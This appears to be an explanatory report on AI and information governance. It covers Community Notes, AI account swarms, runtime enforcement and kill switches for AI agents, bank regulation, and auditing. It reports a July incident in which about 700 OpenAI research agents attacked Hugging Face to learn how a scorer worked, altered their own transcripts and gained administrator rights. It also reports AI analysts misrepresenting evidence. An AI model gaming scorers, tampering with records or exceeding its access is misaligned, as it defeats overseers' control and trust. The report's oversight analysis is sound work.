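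AI has shortened the time it takes to write a note more than the time raters take to reach a verdict on it. The Community Writer proposed the first lasting note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. But R Street found that raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on AI notes and 6.3 hours on human ones, and about 5 hours by early 2026. Posts are typically about 3 hours old when they appear on the largest list open to AI writers, so if writing took no time, a typical note would appear after roughly 8 hours. In the model above, two thirds of a post's views would have happened by then. Even if the program received every post immediately, half of the views would happen during the 5 hours of rating.

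### Why people still rate the notes

Raters are now the scarce resource. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, proposed notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). To conserve ratings, the Community Writer predicts which notes will fail and withdraws some after as few as three ratings.

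X could remove the bottleneck by letting AI rate the notes as well as write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed the current arrangement, leaves all rating to people, partly to maintain trust and partly because their ratings help train the AI to write better notes.

There are two further reasons to keep human raters. First, the Community Writer uses models trained on past ratings to choose its notes, so a similar model acting as the judge would probably share its blind spots, including the one for jokes. Second, X's own team now writes about half of the visible notes, and if its software also approved them, the company would decide by itself which posts to correct. A fault or bias in that one writer would also affect about half of all corrections at once.

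People can contribute without slowing the process much further. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, a feature X is testing in which an AI drafts a note and revises it after raters suggest changes. X also automatically attaches an approved note to other posts that contain the same image or link. *Community Notes Across Platforms* examines whether Bluesky, a rival network, could use notes from X. Some of the Bluesky posts that matched a note appeared only after raters on X had approved it, so readers could have seen the correction from the start.

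People decide slowly, and only once, whether a claim is misleading, and software then quickly applies the decision to every copy. This saves the most time for claims that keep coming back. But a mistake also spreads to every copy, so if a note loses its approval, X should withdraw it everywhere at once.

### Coordinated AI accounts

A network of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular without making any false claim that a note could correct. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned about this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal Science in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities over time, pursue a shared goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

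Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted identical text. A language model can phrase every post differently, so Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for statistically unlikely coordination and outside auditors to check the results. They also propose testing detectors on simulated swarms.

Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so they will post in the same period about 10 × 10 / 288 ≈ 0.35 times a day, or ten times a month. If they did so a hundred times in a month, that would suggest someone is coordinating them. However, fans watching the same football match also post at the same time, as do protesters at the same march. A detector therefore needs other evidence, such as shared logins or payments, before anyone closes an account.

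The full swarm is mostly a forecast, but researchers and companies have observed parts of it:

- In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 accounts on Twitter (now X) that used ChatGPT to write posts. They found them because some had accidentally published the model's standard refusals.
- In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude also decided when they should like or share other people's posts. None of their content went viral.
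- Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum for about four months and posted more than 1,700 comments. The moderators learned of it in 2025, when the researchers told them.

The Reddit case is the most worrying for detection, because the moderators might never have noticed. None of the three cases shows that AI accounts changed an election or public opinion at large. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. But persuading a volunteer who has agreed to read an argument is easier than getting the attention of someone scrolling past it.

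### A wrong block on speech

Automatic containment works well in computer security partly because mistakes are usually bearable. If a program wrongly isolates a server, the company notices the outage and reconnects the machine. Mistakes are harder to accept when a program blocks people's speech, because wrongly blocking it is censorship.

One difference is that restoring a post doesn't restore its audience. In October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop under its rule against hacked material. It reversed the decision within two days, and Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, later called the block a mistake. By the model above, a post that loses its first two days loses almost all its readers.

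Blocking speech also differs from isolating a server in who is harmed by a mistake. A company that isolates its own server suffers the disruption and gets the protection, so it has good reason to set the threshold sensibly. When a platform or government wrongly blocks speech, the harm falls on the speaker and the readers, and the platform or government may even benefit if the speaker was a critic. People who never saw a post cannot complain that it is missing. The earlier calculation for isolating a server, which compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm prevented, is therefore much less reliable here. Nobody can fairly measure the harm of suppressing an argument, and whoever estimates it may benefit from a particular answer.

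The objection doesn't rule out all automation. Platforms automatically remove copies of known images of child sexual abuse, and few people object, because someone has already judged the original and the context hardly matters. Closing a fake account doesn't silence a citizen, provided the account really is fake. Inaction can also harm free speech if thousands of fake accounts drown out real people. But the objection is strong against removing disputed claims at machine speed, as the tariff pause shows. The official denial was the best evidence available on 7 April, and two days later the government announced the pause it had denied considering.

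### Removal, labels, warnings and slower sharing

Platforms have gentler options than removal, and these differ in how soon they can start and in what happens if they are wrong.

| Measure | When it can start | Main weakness | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | As soon as someone or something flags the post | Copies survive elsewhere | A true statement disappears |
| Label or note | After a check, usually hours later | Most readers have already gone | Readers can still see the post and judge for themselves |
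| Warning in advance | Before the false claim appears | Someone has to foresee the claim or the method | Readers may distrust true reports |
| Slower sharing | Immediately, for every post | Doesn't tell anyone what is false | True news spreads more slowly too |

Labels are weaker than removal but can lead to it. Renault and colleagues cite experiments in which warning labels reduced the sharing of false news by 25% to 46%. People also often delete their own posts once a note is attached. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a visible note roughly doubles the odds of deletion, which takes down false posts without anyone overruling the people who wrote them. However, labelling some posts may lead readers to assume that unlabelled ones are true.

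Warnings issued before disinformation appears need no detection time. In February 2022 the US government said that Russia was planning to stage a video as a pretext for invading Ukraine, so people would have known to suspect the video if it had appeared. A warning this specific is possible only when someone knows what is coming. General warnings are easier to prepare but have smaller effects. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about common manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques.

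Platforms can slow sharing without judging what is shared. Before the 2020 election, Twitter prompted users to add a comment before reposting, and total reposts fell by 20%. In the same year, WhatsApp let users forward an already widely forwarded message to only one chat at a time, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. Neither figure measures how much of the content people didn't share was false.

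Friction of this kind also gives corrections more time. If it doubled the half-life of a post from 5 hours to 10, a note added after 15 hours would come before 35% of the views, compared with 13% without the friction. A platform could apply it only to posts that are spreading unusually fast and have no clear source, and let it expire after an hour unless a person renews it. The platform would have to exempt urgent warnings about floods or fires, so someone needs to decide beforehand which accounts may send them.

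## Enforcing rules on AI agents while they act

A company has more control over its own AI agents than a platform has over its users, because the company can make every agent action pass a check before it takes effect. In this process, called runtime enforcement, a program compares each action with rules that people wrote beforehand and can block it. Researchers and software vendors published several designs for such programs in 2026, but most have no test results.

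### One email from start to finish

Suppose an AI customer-support agent tries to email a summary of a complaint to an outside supplier. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) trace an email like this through a system that their company, Aurite AI, is trying out with a few customers. The system has to identify the agent, intercept the email, check it against the rules, decide what happens to it and record the decision.

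A helper program running beside the agent identifies it by obtaining a digital credential that expires within minutes. The credential depends on facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running. If the agent used an employee's password instead, its actions would look like that employee's in the logs. The company also needs a register of each agent's owner and purpose, but this doesn't cover agents that nobody registered. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. A valid credential also doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the agent's software.

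The system must then hold the email and check its recipient and content before it leaves, because permission to use the mail server doesn't determine who may receive what. The check also has to be on the only route to the mail server, or the agent could bypass it.

The comparison works only if a rule exists for this kind of action, and agents often try things nobody anticipated. Aurite's system refuses any action it has no rule for and lists it for a person to review. A refused agent may retry many times, so the list has one entry for each type of action instead of one for each attempt. Legitimate actions that have no rule must also wait until someone writes one.

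The program can now allow the email, block it, delay it or refer it to a person. If the program breaks down, Oswal and Cadeddu want it to refuse everything. That is safer than letting agents work unchecked, but a program that works 99.9% of the time would stop every agent for almost nine hours a year.

Finally, the system records the decision in a signed log. Each entry depends mathematically on the one before it, so an auditor with an earlier copy can detect later changes. But this step can fail unnoticed. At Aurite, a program meant to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Testing it every hour with a deliberately faulty entry would probably have exposed the problem on the first day.

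### Reading first and emailing second

Checking each action by itself is not enough. Suppose the support agent may read a confidential file and send outside email, because its work requires both. But it may not send outside email after reading the file, because the email could reveal the file's contents.

| Earlier action | Proposed action | Check of single actions | Check of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
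| None | Read confidential file | Allow | Allow |
| None | Send outside email | Allow | Allow |
| Sent outside email | Read confidential file | Allow | Allow |
| Read confidential file | Send outside email | Allow | Block |

A filter that searches emails for account numbers would catch some leaks, but it would miss a summary in the agent's own words.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express such rules as a formula. A policy π takes four inputs and returns the probability that the proposed action would break a rule:

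π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent, including its registered owner and purpose.
- P is the path, the series of steps the agent has taken so far in this task. Each step has a type (such as reading a file), an input and an output.
- s* is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is the shared state, a record of relevant facts about all the company's agents.

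For the email rule, π is 1 if s* sends data outside the company and P includes reading a confidential file, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary permission uses only A and the type of s*, so its result does not depend on what the agent did before. An instruction not to leak data is not a policy in this sense, because it makes a leak less likely but cannot stop one.

For this rule, the program only has to keep a record of whether the agent has read a confidential file during the task. It doesn't have to reread the whole path before every action, so the check stays fast even when a task has thousands of steps.

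A policy can also return a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a company rates its files from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and the most sensitive file the agent has read is a 3. Under one of the paper's sample policies, sending an email outside the company then scores 3/4 = 0.75. The company might allow actions with low scores, refer those in the middle to a person and block the rest.

If several policies apply, the program combines their scores:

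v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.05 give v = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, so the program may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula treats the policies as independent, but if all ten react to the same feature of the email, the real chance of a violation may still be about 5%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies for a while without blocking anything, to see what they would have stopped.

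The scores also need to match how often violations occur. If 1,000 actions each score 0.7, about 700 of them should be violations, but nobody has enough labelled records to check this. The paper's goal is to get as much useful work as possible from a company's agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget, which requires accurate scores.

The email rule is harder to apply when agents work together. One agent could read the file and give a summary to a second, which has never opened the file and sends the email. The shared state has to pass the restriction on to the second agent before the email goes out. If the record takes 200 milliseconds to update and the second agent sends its email after 50, the check will miss the violation. The program could make agents wait for the update, but that would slow them down.

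The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. After reading a salary file, the agent could not email a caterer about lunch during the same task. The restriction could be lifted if the agent started a new task with an empty memory. If the agent kept its memory between tasks, the restriction would have to remain because that memory would still contain the salaries.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not try to evade the checks, which they consider a fragile assumption for more capable agents.

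### What the tests measured

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei. It reduces each action to who wants to do what to which object, then looks for a matching rule. Rules can cover whole categories, so a ban on reading health information automatically applies to genetic test results once someone has classified them as health information.

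In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues don't report how many violations the prototype caught or how many harmless actions it blocked. The prototype also checks each action separately, so it would miss the forbidden email unless someone added a memory of earlier steps.

A ten-millisecond check is short compared with the other delays in an agent's work. A task with 1,000 steps of two seconds each takes 33 minutes, and checking every step adds 10 seconds. If the program refers 1% of the steps to a person who needs five minutes to answer each one, the agent waits another 50 minutes.

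The only error rates come from simulated robots. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials in which a robot arm on a moving base carried out tasks such as grasping and delivering objects. In half of them, the robot's software attempted something it had no permission to do. In the other half, the robot began a permitted action and then something went wrong, such as a person coming too close.

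The checks before each action stopped 96.2% of the unauthorised attempts and rejected no legitimate ones. Two simpler systems, which checked actions only beforehand, did equally well. But the simpler systems missed every problem that arose after the robot started moving, while the full system kept watching and detected 61.3% of these problems. The robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of these cases under the full system and in all of them under the simpler systems.

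| Proposal | What exists | Delay | Violations caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Formula, with a vendor's product in development | No data | No data | No data |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | Private pilots | No data | No data | No data |
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Design on paper | Target below 100 ms | No data | No data |
| Joshi and colleagues | Prototype on one computer | Below 10 ms | No data | No data |
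| Qin and colleagues | Simulation of robots | 0.17 s on average to recover from a fault | 96.2% before an action, 61.3% during it | 0% |

These results are weak evidence about office software. In the simulation, six kinds of problem occurred equally often, which is unlikely in real work. Zero wrong blocks in about 500 legitimate actions is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 wrong blocks a day among a million harmless actions.

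The first two proposals in the table also come from people with a commercial interest. Kaptein and colleagues are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing the product, and Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite. Both groups acknowledge in their papers that they have no experimental results.

### Which decisions a machine can make alone

People cannot approve every action of a busy agent, and a reviewer with too many requests may stop reading them. Companies therefore need to decide beforehand which responses a machine may carry out alone. This depends on whether the response is reversible and how harmful a mistake or a delay for human review would be.

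Suppose the program estimates a probability p that an email will leak confidential data. A leak costs H, blocking a harmless email costs C, and waiting for a person costs W. If the person always decides correctly, the expected costs are

- p × H for allowing the email
- (1 − p) × C for blocking it
- W for asking a person

The program should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If H is 50,000, C is 100 and W is 10, the program should allow the email when p is below 0.02%, block it when p is above 90%, and ask a person in between. If the email is urgent and W is 60, the program should allow it when p is below 0.12% and block it when p is above 40%. If W is 100 or more, asking is never worthwhile, so the program should block the email when p is above 0.2% and allow it otherwise.

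A mistake costs less if it can be reversed. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes before sending it, the company can stop a leak it discovers in that time. Suppose this reduces the expected cost of a leak to 500. With a waiting cost of 10, the program can then allow emails with up to a 2% risk of a leak.

This calculation applies to an action that has not happened yet, so a delay cannot make the leak worse. If an agent is already deleting files, every minute of waiting adds to the damage, so the program should pause the agent first and ask a person afterwards.

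Applied to some common responses, the three criteria suggest the following division.

| Response | Can someone undo it? | Cost if it is a mistake | Cost of waiting for a person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an outgoing email | Yes | Short delay | Low while the email is on hold | Machine holds it, person may release it |
| Cancel an agent's credential | Yes, but the task may stay unfinished | Lost work | High if the agent is doing harm | Machine |
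| Freeze a suspicious payment | Yes | Late payment | Money may disappear | Machine, for a limited time |
| Reverse payments already made | Only partly | Innocent people lose money | Low if the money is frozen | Person |
| Delete data an agent created | Only with a backup | Permanent loss | Usually low | Person |

A pre-authorised action can also carry a duty. In AgenticRei, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. The system sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it, but it cannot make the agent comply. Having the enforcement program send the notice itself would be safer where possible.

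An agent's permissions can grow without anyone deciding that they should. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that start with an agent that only gives advice, then drop one confirmation after another until it acts by itself under the old, lighter supervision. They propose writing the limit on the agent's authority into the rules. For example, a payments agent might need the treasury department's approval for every payment above a set amount. Raising that amount would then require changing a rule, which leaves a record. However, the prototype does not yet have a secure procedure for deciding who may change which rules.

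### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Aurite's system checks at every request whether someone has switched the agent off, so a kill switch takes effect at the agent's next action. If agents could instead continue until their credentials expired, an agent that acts once a second and has five minutes left on its credential could take 300 more actions.

But stopping an agent midway can itself do damage. Suppose an online shop tells an agent to raise the prices of 8,000 products by 5%, and someone stops it after 3,000. The shop now has inconsistent prices. If another agent starts from the beginning, the first 3,000 prices rise twice, by 10.25% in total.

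To undo the change, the shop needs a record of each old price. It must also check whether anyone has changed a price since, because restoring the old one would erase the later change. The program that restores the prices needs its own access to the database, since the kill switch has taken away the agent's.

The shop could avoid most of this by having the agent prepare all 8,000 prices in a draft and publish them together. If someone stops the agent before then, customers see no change. Database designers have long used this all-or-nothing principle. For longer tasks, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 that each step be paired with another that compensates for it, as cancelling a hotel room compensates for booking it. Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation, because the hotel may charge a fee. If an email has already gone out,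 the company can only send a correction. An agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until last, after any approval it needs.

Undoing a long task is also unreliable. If an agent has made 50 changes and each reversal works 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 work is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

Robots pose an additional problem because a robot that stops moving may still be in a dangerous position. For example, cutting the power to an arm may make it drop what it is holding. Qin and colleagues' system can pause, stop, return to a safe state or ask a person. Each of the robot's skills can have its own procedure for returning to a safe state. For grasping, the procedure is to release the object and pull the arm away, which would be dangerous if the object were a pan of hot oil. In simulation, the system recovered from 90.7% of faults, but attempts to return to an earlier state succeeded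 only 53.3% of the time.

The same problems arise when an enforcement program fails and refuses everything, because many agents then stop mid-task at the same time. Companies should simulate such an outage before giving agents tasks that are hard to interrupt.

### How many agents companies monitor

It is unclear how many agents companies monitor, partly because reports of the most quoted survey contradict each other. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced that 47% of the agents at large British and American firms were not actively monitored and secured. But longform.social gives the average unmonitored share as 53%, and Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* also reports that more than half were unmonitored. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use 47.1% as the monitored share in one place and the unmonitored share in another. Someone probably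 confused the two shares, but about half of the agents had no active monitoring in either case.

Even this is a rough estimate. The December 2025 survey asked 750 IT executives and practitioners, and 53% is an average of their firms' percentages. If one firm monitors all of its 10 agents and another monitors none of its 90, the average share of unmonitored agents is 50%, although 90% of the agents are unmonitored. Gravitee also extrapolated its total of three million agents, multiplying the average of 36.9 agents per firm by about 85,000 firms with at least 250 employees.

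Monitoring an agent also doesn't mean being able to stop it. A firm might count its agents as monitored if it reads their logs the next morning, when it is too late to block anything. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite another survey in which 38% of organisations monitored the whole sequence from an agent's instructions through its tool use to its output. Only 17% monitored interactions between agents, so few could apply the email rule when one agent reads the file and another sends the email. Even OpenAI did little monitoring of the research tests that led to the July attack.

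The gap exists partly because runtime enforcement takes more work to build. In Oswal and Cadeddu's comparison, an agent under runtime enforcement needed several times as much code as the same agent without it. Later agents can reuse most of that code, so the extra work falls mainly on the first. Oswal and Cadeddu think the biggest obstacle to adoption is the helper program that every agent needs. They also admit that simpler checks inside the agent are enough if it can do only a few fixed things and nobody outside the company needs proof of what it did.

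### What US bank regulators require

Banks already have to control the statistical models they use, for instance to score borrowers, but the US guidance on these models doesn't cover AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical theory behind it, so it would cover neither an agent nor a simple rule-based program that checks the agent.

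Joshi and colleagues point out that each bank still has to govern the systems that the guidance excludes. Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Examiners have begun asking banks about AI agents. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that by June they were asking whether banks had kill switches and human oversight for AI. By October they were asking how banks limit, monitor, approve and audit agents' actions and how they can shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

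On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers permissions, human approval for consequential decisions, records for reconstructing what an agent did, and how a bank would suspend an AI system or reverse harmful actions. These are most of the steps in runtime enforcement, and the OCC added them less than seven months after leaving agents out of the April guidance.

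The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank that cannot stop its agents breaks no new rule. Examiners can still object if they find a bank's technology unsafe, but they have to distinguish a dangerous system from a careful trial. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked banks and the public how its examiners should do this.

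## Continuous audit and the investigation of incidents

An audit gives customers and regulators an independent judgment, based on evidence, of whether a company enforces rules on its AI agents as it claims. Without one, they have only the company's word. Monitoring can show that an agent is breaking a rule now, while an auditor checks whether the monitoring was running, whether its records are complete and whether anyone acted on them. For example, an auditor could have noticed that Aurite's verification program was checking nothing.

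A developer's safety claim must be precise enough for evidence to refute it. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers make specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or refute them. "Our model is safe" is too vague to test. But if a developer claims that training never rewarded a model for undermining its controls, an evaluator can search the training data for counterexamples.

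### Tests on every transaction

*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper, describes an early continuous auditing program that they worked on at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The program audited a large billing system. It compared figures from the billing system's existing reports with expected values and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. Minor alarms went to the staff who ran the system, and more serious ones went to auditors, who investigated.

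Traditional auditors test a sample, which can easily miss something rare. Suppose 20 of a company's million payments lacked approval. An auditor who checks 500 payments at random has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of them. A program can check all the payments and find every one without a recorded approval. But if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the auditor has about 1,000 false exceptions to review, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

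Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) showed the benefit of complete data in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs as an Analytical Procedure in Auditing*. They analysed the purchasing records of a large European bank and found payments without approval and cases where one person had done two jobs that the bank's rules kept separate. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same records by conventional methods and missed these problems, so the study compares the two approaches directly, though at only one bank.

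Companies adopted continuous auditing more slowly than its inventors hoped. In a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PwC, half of the US companies said their internal auditors used some form of continuous auditing or monitoring, up from 35% a year earlier, but "some form" can mean a single automated test. When Vasarhelyi and colleagues interviewed internal auditors at nine leading companies for a 2012 study, most had barely moved beyond traditional methods.

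Continuous audit speeds up the collection of evidence far more than the judgment of it. A program can check a payment within seconds, but someone still has to find out why an approval is missing and whether the explanation is true. External auditors of listed companies still normally give their opinion on the accounts once a year, decades after Vasarhelyi and Halper's paper.

### Annual audits of models that last a few months

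Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. If audits take place every T months, and each report appears L months after the auditor gathered the evidence, the evidence in the latest report is on average

L + T/2

months old.

| Arrangement | T | L | Average age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 12 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Quarterly audit | 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months |
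| Continuous evidence, monthly report | 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Continuous evidence, monthly report, faster judgment | 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month |

Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Under an annual audit, the evidence available in November would on average have dated from March, three months before Fable 5 came out. More frequent audits shorten this delay at first, but the time auditors need to reach a judgment soon makes up most of it.

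The closest thing to a regular audit across AI companies has the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (copies that run outside the company's control) but could not make them very hard to remove. METR published the report in May and expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months. The July attack happened before the next assessment, which METR had tentatively planned for late 2026.

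An annual audit can still be useful if it covers the developer's procedures as well as its current model. Financial auditors routinely test whether a control worked throughout the year. An AI auditor could likewise check whether a developer ran the promised tests before each release, even if it released ten models. The law could require an extra audit after a serious incident or a large jump in capability.

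California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This would have encouraged audits without requiring them. Another California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Registration does not create any audits, but it would make it easier to exclude a dishonest auditor.

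### Six days at OpenAI

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how they worked.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent it could find that had used the main message board. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board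 and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The additional visits changed the report considerably. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a project stage, but it was part of an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, even an impossible one, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

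The investigators checked whether their data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good audit test because it starts from a separate record. But even if all 100 messages had matched, a sample this small could not rule out a gap of about 3%.

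Agents had deliberately altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer they imagined, but a human investigator would read the same transcripts. The 7% is a minimum because Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more skilful changes, and their automated search missed some alterations they already knew about.

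Agents may also have altered the message board before it was copied. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought important changes unlikely but could not rule them out. If an independent copy had been made continuously on a system the agents could not reach, the investigators could have compared the two.

OpenAI also set important limits. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they mentioned every important removal.

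The report therefore explains the agents' actions much better than it explains why training had made them willing to take those actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full investigation needs, including the ability to run the models, search their training data and interview staff. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months. That would be too slow to contain an attack, but a developer could keep the affected type of model out of use until the investigation ends.

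### Using one AI to investigate another

Three people could not have read the evidence themselves. Working ten hours a day for six days, they would have had 180 hours in total. At 250 words a minute, reading the 1,300 transcripts would have taken 65,000 hours even if each had contained only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and many were several times longer.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)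 quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate lying, but they doubt they would have noticed it.

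Whether an auditor may rely on such help depends on what the AI is doing. If the AI finds a message in which an agent plans to steal a password, a person can read the message and confirm the finding, so the AI's possible bias matters little. But if it reports that no other agent stole a password, the auditor cannot confirm this without repeating the search.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they use the work of a client's internal auditors, who are the client's own employees. International auditing standards allow this only if the internal auditors are competent, systematic in their work and objective enough. The external auditors must repeat some of that work and make the important judgments themselves.

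These conditions can be adapted to AI. An auditor can measure an AI's competence by hiding known violations in the records it checks. If the AI finds all of 60 hidden cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 5%, since an AI that missed 5% would find all 60 only about once in 22 attempts. The result is little evidence of how well the AI detects unfamiliar violations, and a deceptive AI might recognise the planted cases and report only those.

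A model's objectivity is harder to establish when it investigates a model of the same kind, since the two may share weaknesses. The auditor can also search the same records with a model from another developer and have a person examine the cases where the two models disagree. Companies may not want to send confidential records to a competitor, but the auditor could run a downloadable model on site, as Hugging Face did after the attack. A model related to the one under investigation is still useful for searching, translating and sorting evidence, but an auditor should not rely on it alone to conclude that nothing happened or to decide whether an agent meant to deceive.

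### Evaluators inside the companies

The investigators began nine days after OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Embedded evaluators, researchers from another organisation who work inside an AI company for weeks or longer, could have started the same day OpenAI realised this, because they would already have had accounts and a signed agreement.

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 29 September both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies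 still have considerable control over what evaluators examine and publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their promises differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe Anthropic's terms for METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) introduces the most detailed of OpenAI's arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of that arrangement.

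| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Those OpenAI has approved, and Apollo can ask for others |
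| Publication | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it lets the company withhold confirmation when an employee has noticed a real problem that left no other trace.

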